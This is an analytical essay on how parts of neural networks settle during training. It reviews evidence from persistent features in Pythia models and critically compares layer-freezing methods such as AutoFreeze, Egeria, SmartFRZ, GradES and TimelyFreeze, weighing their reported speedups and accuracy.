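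Resetting a part to a later checkpoint measures how much the network depends on what that part learned after the checkpoint. In the two-weight example, resetting the fully trained $a$ to its value at step 51 raises the loss by about 0.0001, while doing the same to $b$ raises it by 0.005. Weight $b$ looks more important by this test because it had learned almost nothing by step 51. A layer is both settled and important if resetting it to the checkpoint raises the loss only a little and replacing its weights with random ones raises it a lot. A large increase from the checkpoint reset is harder to interpret, since a harmless rotation of the representation can cause it.

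Stosic and Stosic (2021), in *Search Spaces for Neural Model Training*, ran a related experiment on individual weights. They identified which weights of ResNet50 would remain if they kept only the largest quarter. These weights stayed correlated with their own past values over a large part of training. The others soon lost this correlation and moved almost at random.

They then trained sparse networks, in which only some weights are used in the computation at any time, but the rest still receive updates and can be swapped in. Resetting the inactive weights to zero about every 1,000 steps did no harm, but resetting them at every step raised the error. The inactive weights seem to help by moving briefly away from zero, which opens up other routes for training, rather than by storing anything for long.

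In these networks, the weights that pruning would remove are less persistent than the ones it would keep, the opposite of what Feng and Tu's result suggests. But a persistent weight isn't necessarily settled. A weight that grows steadily correlates perfectly with its past values yet never stops moving, and weights often become large by growing steadily. Choosing which weights to keep by size may therefore have produced much of the correlation. Size is also an imperfect guide to importance, as Chen, Yin and colleagues found.

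### Persistent features in Pythia

*Features have life history. And we should care* is the most direct test of the link between settling and importance in language models. The researchers followed features in four layers of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M across seven checkpoints. They counted a feature as persistent if its chain of matches covered at least four of the six checkpoints after the start of training. Pythia-160M had 51 persistent features and Pythia-410M had 49.

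They removed all the persistent features from all four layers at once and measured how much the model's loss rose above its value with the autoencoders intact. For comparison, they removed two other groups of about the same size. The first contained less persistent features that, like the persistent ones, cover many other features, meaning that they fire on most of the tokens where those features fire. The second contained "leaves", which cover no other features and are usually narrow. The table gives the rise in loss in nats, with 95% intervals.

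| Features removed | Pythia-160M | Pythia-410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Leaves | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

A rise of 0.90 nats means that the typical probability the model gives to the correct next token falls by about 59%. That is a large effect for a few dozen of the 2,408 active features.

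Comparing the first two rows isolates persistence. In the smaller model, the evidence for a difference is weak. The intervals overlap from 0.51 to 0.90, and if the two estimates were independent, the difference of 0.33 would have a standard error of about 0.25, so it could easily be due to chance. The researchers evaluated both groups on the same 32 chunks of text, so a paired comparison might be more precise, but they report only separate intervals. In the larger model, the difference is clear, and it appeared again in every repeated run at that size.

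The order of the two control groups reversed in the larger model, however. Removing leaves did no measurable harm in the smaller model, but in the larger one it did more harm than removing the less persistent features. The paper reports that removing persistent features did about 91 times as much harm as removing leaves in the smaller model, but the denominator of that ratio is indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model the ratio is about 2.

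Another problem is that the persistent group may simply fire more often than the less persistent one, which would give its features more chances to do damage when they are missing. The researchers matched the two groups by layer and position in the hierarchy but not by firing rate, and features that fired broadly at step 1,000 were far more likely to survive. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter lasted until the end, compared with 0.6% of the narrowest.

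They did match the leaves for firing rate, and removing persistent features still did more damage in both models, so frequency probably isn't the whole explanation. But leaves also differ from persistent features in their place in the hierarchy, so both control groups differ from the persistent features in more than persistence. Leaves may also have been hard to match closely, because in the larger model the median leaf fires on 0.9% of tokens and the median feature at the top of the hierarchy fires on 4.8%.

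The real gap may be larger than the measured one. A single missed match breaks a chain, so some of the features counted as "less persistent" may have persisted.

In an appendix, the paper splits the smaller model's 51 persistent features into two groups. Nineteen had unclear meanings or responded to debris such as broken characters, fragments of Chinese, Japanese or Korean text, and web-page separators. Removing these 19 raised the loss by 0.91 nats, while removing the other 32, which mostly had recognizable meanings, raised it by 0.001. The interval for the first figure is very wide (0.06 to 2.55), so a few unusual chunks of text may account for much of the increase. But the group of 32 is a counterexample to the idea that settled parts are important, because these features persisted through most of training and removing them all together did no measurable damage.

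The evidence that persistent features form early also depends partly on the definition of "persistent". A feature must be present at at least four of the six checkpoints to count, which excludes any that first appear after step 40,000. When the researchers required all six, the share of persistent features that existed by step 1,000 rose from 73% to 100%. They take this as support for early formation, but the share had to be 100% because step 1,000 is the first checkpoint.

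They used a classifier to predict which features would persist, based on firing patterns at step 1,000. Given one feature that would persist and one that wouldn't, it ranked the pair correctly about 80% of the time. But persistent features were so rare that only 4 of its top 37 picks in the smaller model persisted. How broadly a feature fired was among the strongest predictors, which fits the concern about firing rates.

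The last experiment separates what a feature responds to from what it does. By step 1,000, the persistent features already fired on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still about as far from the final ones as random directions would be. The researchers took the fully trained models and gave each persistent feature its direction from step 1,000, leaving everything else unchanged. The loss rose by 0.96 nats in the smaller model and 0.61 in the larger one, slightly more than when they removed the features.

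The extra damage makes sense geometrically. Removing a feature leaves out one vector, while giving it a nearly perpendicular direction also adds a wrong vector of the same length, which makes the error about 1.4 times as long. The firing pattern of these features had settled, but that was not enough to make them work in the finished network. They could still have been useful at step 1,000, when the rest of the network may have been using their old directions.

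A better test of persistence would pair each persistent feature with a less persistent one from the same layer that fires as often and as strongly. It would remove each feature separately on the same text, then repeat the comparison with several autoencoder seeds. Firing rates couldn't explain any difference between the effects of removing the two features.

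## Freezing parts that have settled

If part of a network has settled, freezing it should not make the trained network worse. A practical way to test any measure of settling is therefore to freeze the parts it identifies as settled, finish training, and compare the result with a run in which everything kept training. The test shows only whether a part still needed to change, not whether it is important, since a layer of dead units would also pass.

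Equal accuracy is weak evidence by itself, because the training run may have been longer than necessary. Two controls would help, though few studies include either. The first freezes the same amount of the network at the same point in training, but chooses the parts at random. If that works just as well, the measure of settling added nothing. The second trains the whole network on a shorter schedule that uses no more computation than the frozen run. If it reaches the same accuracy, stopping earlier would have saved as much computation as freezing did.

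### How much freezing can save

The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass because it computes two gradients in each layer, one for the layer's weights and one for its inputs. The input gradient is then used to compute the gradients in the previous layer. If a layer's forward pass and each of its two gradients take 1 unit of computation, the layer takes 3 units per step and a network of 24 equal layers takes 72.

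Freezing the first 8 layers removes the need to compute both weight gradients and input gradients in those layers, because no trainable layer comes before them. If the 8 frozen layers are scattered through the network, only their weight gradients can be skipped, because input gradients still have to pass through them to reach trainable layers closer to the input.

| Frozen for the second half of training | Units saved per step | Saved over the whole run |
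|---|---|---|
| First 8 layers | 16 of 72 | 11% |
| 8 scattered layers | 8 of 72 | 6% |
| First 8 layers, with their outputs stored | 24 of 72 | 17% |
| All 24 layers, the upper limit without storing outputs | 48 of 72 | 33% |

Storing outputs works because frozen layers at the input end always give the same output for the same input. When Liu and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, reading the stored outputs for a minibatch took about 25 milliseconds, and computing one layer's forward pass took 11. Storage therefore saves time once more than two layers are frozen. It only helps if the network sees the same examples again, so it's useless for pretraining on text that appears once.

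Unless the outputs of frozen layers are stored, freezing can at most remove the whole backward pass. That would make training three times as fast, but only if everything were frozen from the first step. Any larger speedup must come partly from something else.

### Fine-tuning

Freeze Training, which Raghu and colleagues proposed in 2017, freezes layers one after another, starting from the input end. FreezeOut, which Andrew Brock and others published the same year, lowers each layer's learning rate to zero on a fixed schedule, starting with the first layer. AutoFreeze instead freezes layers based on changes in gradient size during training.

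With freezing alone, AutoFreeze fine-tuned BERT 1.55 to 2.05 times as fast as full fine-tuning for the same number of passes through the data. Storing outputs as well raised the maximum speedup to 2.55 times. On four text-classification datasets, the best accuracy fell by at most 0.1 percentage points. On three other language tasks, scores fell by 0.6 to 0.9 points.

Liu and colleagues also compared AutoFreeze with freezing a fixed set of layers from the start, but not at equal training time. On a small paraphrase dataset, fixed freezing took half the usual time and cut accuracy from 87% to 76%, while AutoFreeze took 85% of the usual time and kept accuracy at 86%. On a sentiment dataset, fixed freezing was almost as accurate as AutoFreeze (91.5% against 91.6%) and finished sooner.

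Li, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *SmartFRZ*, trained a small network to predict when each layer can be frozen. Its input is a history of 1,024 randomly chosen weights from the layer. To make the training labels, the researchers used runs for which they already had the finished network, and checked whether the layer's CKA score with it had leveled off. The small network learns to predict the result of that check from the weights alone. The method can freeze layers in any order.

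When Li and colleagues fine-tuned ResNet50 on CIFAR-100, SmartFRZ reached the same accuracy as full training (81.7%) with 48% less computation, but only 29% less time. On CIFAR-10, it used 34% less computation and 25% less time. A FreezeOut schedule tuned to take about as long as SmartFRZ came within 0.3 points of its accuracy on both datasets, so the predictor made little difference for this network. For VGG11, another image classifier, the gap was 1.2 to 1.4 points.

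GradES has the largest reported speedups, from 1.57 to 7.22 times. The 7.22 figure compares LoRA plus GradES with full fine-tuning of a 0.6-billion-parameter model. LoRA alone was 7.34 times as fast as full fine-tuning, so adding GradES slowed it slightly. In like-for-like comparisons on five language models, GradES made full fine-tuning 1.32 to 1.64 times as fast, and LoRA 0.98 to 1.15 times as fast.

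Even the like-for-like gains may have little to do with freezing individual matrices. GradES ends the run once it has frozen every matrix. In four of the five models, full fine-tuning with GradES used 55% of the usual computation, the same share of the run that Wen and colleagues set aside as a grace period. Frozen matrices still pass gradients back, so freezing all of them for the remaining 45% of the steps would save at most a third of that, or 15% of the total. The 45% saving most likely means that these runs stopped almost as soon as the freezing rule took effect. That conflicts with the paper's account of the timing, in which the larger models had frozen most of their matrices about 40% of the way through training, before such a grace period would have ended.

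Average accuracy changed by −0.4 to +0.3 points, which suggests that the second half of fine-tuning had little effect. The obvious control would be to stop ordinary fine-tuning at 55%. Wen and colleagues did compare GradES with standard early stopping, but frequent validation checks made the early-stopping runs slower than full fine-tuning.

### Training from scratch

Freezing too early does more harm when a network starts from random weights. In *EGERIA*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2022) trained ResNet-56, a small image classifier, for 200 passes through CIFAR-10. Freezing a group of layers at pass 20 or 50 lowered the final accuracy by up to about 2 points.

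The Egeria system freezes nothing until the training loss has stopped falling quickly. It then copies the network and rounds the copy's weights to 8 bits, so that running it on ordinary processors takes little compute. This copy serves as a reference model. Every few hundred steps or less, the network and the reference process the same minibatch, and Egeria compares how each model represents the inputs relative to one another. It starts with the group of layers closest to the input. When the difference between the two models has stayed nearly constant for a set number of checks, Egeria freezes that group and moves to the next.

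Egeria regularly replaces its reference with a recent copy of the network. Like AutoFreeze, it can therefore fail to detect that layers are still changing if they change at a constant speed. These layers move about equally far from each new reference, so the smoothed difference stays level.

Egeria unfreezes all the layers once the learning rate has dropped tenfold since the first group froze. It then requires only half as many level readings before freezing them again. Unfreezing is necessary because layers that have settled at one learning rate can move again at a lower one, which lets the weights fluctuate closer to their minimum. In a ResNet-56, the first group of layers stayed at a steady distance from its final state between passes 50 and 90, but moved closer when the learning rate dropped at pass 100.

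This rule suits schedules with sudden drops. If the learning rate falls linearly to zero, a layer frozen halfway through training won't unfreeze until training is 95% complete, which leaves it little time to learn. For schedules that repeatedly raise and lower the learning rate, users have to write their own rule.

Egeria reached the accuracy of ordinary training in 19% to 43% less time on seven models, including a fine-tuned BERT. The baselines were standard PyTorch and ByteScheduler, which speeds up communication between machines without skipping any training. Wang and colleagues also tuned two other freezing rules to take about as long as Egeria. AutoFreeze's rule was 1.5 points less accurate than Egeria for ResNet-50 on ImageNet. It did nearly as well as Egeria on BERT fine-tuning, the task it was designed for.

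Li and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained ResNet50 from scratch on ImageNet.

| Method | Accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|
| Full training | 76.9% | 780 minutes |
| SmartFRZ | 76.8% | 621 minutes |
| FreezeOut schedule | 75.5% | 626 minutes |
| AutoFreeze | 74.1% | 682 minutes |

This is fairly good evidence that the choice of layers and timing matters in training from scratch, since SmartFRZ and the fixed schedule took almost the same time. But the comparison isn't clean, because FreezeOut also changes each layer's learning rate before freezing it, and the developers of a new method may tune it more carefully than its rivals. I put less weight on the SmartFRZ runs on CIFAR-10 from scratch, where even full training reached only 77.5%, while the much smaller ResNet-56 reached 92% on the same data in the Egeria experiments.

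### Equal time and random choice

None of these comparisons gave full training the same reduced budget. *Aletheia* (Saket, 2026) came closer. It measured each layer's gradients on five minibatches before fine-tuning, then added LoRA weights only to the half of the layers with the largest gradients. With the same number of steps, this took 16% to 28% less time than using LoRA on every layer.

Saket then used the saved time to train the selected layers for 25% more steps. In all three models tested, loss on held-out data was still worse than with LoRA on every layer for fewer steps, for example 0.368 against 0.311 for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. The available benchmark scores were mixed or roughly equal.

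The best evidence on choosing at random which weights to freeze comes from TimelyFreeze, which Cho and colleagues designed for models split across several GPUs. Each GPU holds some of the layers and often waits for the others, so freezing weights on a GPU that would have been idle anyway saves no time. TimelyFreeze measures how long each part of a step takes with nothing frozen and with everything frozen, then calculates how much to freeze at each point to finish the step as early as possible without freezing more than necessary. By default, it picks the weights at random.

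Fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model this way processed up to 37% more text per second than the same GPU schedule without freezing. Choosing weights by APF's stability score raised the maximum gain to 40%, or about 28% less time for the same amount of text. Across four schedules, the versions that used APF's or AutoFreeze's scores differed from random choice by at most 0.33 points in average accuracy. All of them stayed within 0.4 points of training without freezing.

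In this experiment, knowing which weights had settled made almost no difference. But the test made it easy for any method to do well, because fine-tuning raised the average score by only about 4 points in total, which left little room for methods to differ. Random selection also doesn't keep any one weight frozen for long. If each step freezes a random third of the weights, every weight still gets about two-thirds of its updates.

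Cho and colleagues estimate that the number of steps needed to reach a given quality is inversely proportional to the share of updates that remain. In one schedule, random freezing skipped about 33% of the updates and cut the time per step by 27%. If every update matters equally, reaching a given quality would take $0.73/0.67$ times as long as without freezing, or about 9% longer. Accuracy held up anyway, which again suggests that fine-tuning used more steps than it needed.

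| System | Baseline for the speedup | Accuracy compared at equal time? | Compared with random freezing? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoFreeze | Full fine-tuning, same number of passes | No | No |
| Egeria | Ordinary training to the same accuracy | Only with other freezing rules | No |
| SmartFRZ | Full training, same number of passes | Only with other freezing rules | No |
| GradES | Full fine-tuning, even for LoRA runs | No | No |
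| Aletheia | LoRA on every layer, same number of steps | Yes, and the loss was worse | No |
| TimelyFreeze | Same GPU schedule without freezing | No | Yes, and the difference was small |

### Which layers to freeze

Layers near the input usually settle first, and freezing them saves the most computation, so most systems start there. In *Freeze Deep, Train Shallow*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) recommend freezing the layers near the output instead during continued pretraining, in which a finished model trains further on a large body of new text.

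They first ran prompts through Qwen3 models and measured, at each layer, how much the probability of the model's eventual answer changed and how much the output changed if they erased the activations for the examples in the prompt. Sensitivity to erasing changed most sharply in the early layers, while the probability of the answer shifted mostly in the deep layers. They concluded that the deep layers should be protected. They then trained a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on 262 billion tokens of Chinese text in three ways and tested it on two sets of Chinese exam questions.

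| Layers trained | C-Eval | CMMLU | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half only | 29.4% | 28.3% | 112 hours |
| All | 26.6% | 25.1% | 141 hours |
| Second half only | 25.4% | 25.2% | 107 hours |

I wouldn't base a general rule on this experiment. The questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%. Two of the three models scored barely above that, and the best was only a few points higher. The comparison also omits the original model's score, so we can't tell whether freezing the deep layers helped the model learn or only limited the damage. Even the final training loss was lowest with the deep layers frozen. Training every layer can reach any solution that training half of them can, so the settings for full training were probably poor.

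*What Should We Freeze?* (Aguilar, 2026) describes Guarded Freezing, a method that chooses what to freeze based on how much damage changing it would do. The method uses one of two scores, depending on whether a frozen unit's inputs can still change.

In some networks, you can cut every connection from trainable units into the frozen ones. Aguilar then freezes the units whose removal would do the most harm, using a score derived from pruning. He tested this on a small image classifier that had learned 100 classes of photographs and then had to learn house numbers. With 70% of units frozen, the classifier kept 57% accuracy on the old task, compared with 52% for an earlier method. When he left the connections in place, choosing units by the score worked worse than choosing them at random.

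Cutting connections isn't practical in a transformer, where every layer reads from and writes to the same residual stream. For transformers, Aguilar estimates how much an update to each weight would disturb the output. If unit $i$ receives input $x_j$, changing the weight between them by $\delta$ changes the unit's sum by $\delta x_j$. The score is therefore

$$r_i^2\,\mathbb{E}[x_j^2],$$

where $r_i$ measures how strongly the unit affects what follows. If two weights feed the same unit and one has inputs ten times as large, its score is 100 times higher. The size of the weight itself doesn't matter.

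He taught a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model 150 invented facts, using a learning rate high enough to damage its old abilities. Every version learned about 99% of the facts. The table gives accuracy on the worst of three older tasks, where chance is about 25%. Every version except full fine-tuning froze all the attention weights, and the last four also froze 35% of the MLP weights.

| What was frozen | Accuracy on the worst old task |
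|---|---|
| Nothing (full fine-tuning) | 26.3% |
| Attention only | 35.6% |
| Plus random MLP weights | 42.6% |
| Plus weights chosen by Wanda, a pruning score | 45.8% |
| Plus weights chosen by expected disturbance | 50.2% |
| Plus weights chosen by Fisher information | 51.1% |

The original model scored 57.7%. Random freezing alone recovered 7 points, and choosing by expected disturbance added almost 8 more. Without the random control, all 15 points would have seemed to come from the selection method. The difference between the disturbance score and Fisher information is too small to be conclusive.

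These experiments don't contradict the settling order, because they have a different goal. Someone using Egeria wants to save time and needs to know which layers have finished learning the current data. In the experiments by Aguilar and by Wu and colleagues, a finished network has to learn something new without losing what it already knows. The researchers choose which layers to freeze before any layer has trained on the new data, so they can't yet measure settling on that data, and the choice depends on where a change would do the most harm.

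The same weight can be a good choice to freeze for one goal and a poor one for the other. Freezing a weight in a flat direction does little harm but protects almost nothing. A weight in a steep direction may need protection from the first step of fine-tuning, even if its gradient on the new data is large. Freezing deep layers to protect them saves less computation than freezing early ones. By the count above, freezing the second half of a network for a whole run saves 17% of the computation, and freezing the first half saves 33%. In Wu and colleagues' experiment, the measured times were closer together, at 21% and 24% less than full training.

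### When a freeze came too early

The most direct way to check whether a part was frozen too early is to copy the network at the moment of freezing and train both copies on the same data, with the part frozen in only one. Two unfrozen copies that see the data in different orders will also differ in performance. If the frozen copy falls behind by more than that difference, the freeze came too early. Testing rare words or rare classes separately helps because a drop in accuracy on them may barely change the average.

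Occasionally computing the frozen layers' gradients is a check that takes less computation. With the first 8 of 24 layers frozen, a full backward pass on one step in 100 adds about 0.3% to the computation. Averaging these gradients reduces the minibatch noise but keeps any real slope. After 25 checks, noise alone should leave an average about a fifth as long as the noise in a single gradient. If a layer's average is much longer than that, changing the layer would still lower the loss. This can happen even if freezing the layer was justified at the time, because the layers after it have changed since.

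A large drop in the learning rate or a switch to new data is a reason to unfreeze a layer without waiting for either sign. Adam's running averages for that layer will be out of date, so the layer's learning rate should start low and rise over a short warmup.

If the same problem keeps coming back, the rule is freezing parts too soon, and a stricter rule may add little training time. When Wang and colleagues halved the number of level readings that Egeria required, accuracy fell and training was only slightly faster. If accuracy doesn't recover after unfreezing, the remaining option is to go back to a checkpoint from before the freeze. This is most likely to be necessary if the parts were frozen early in training from scratch, because learning lost then can be hard to make up later.
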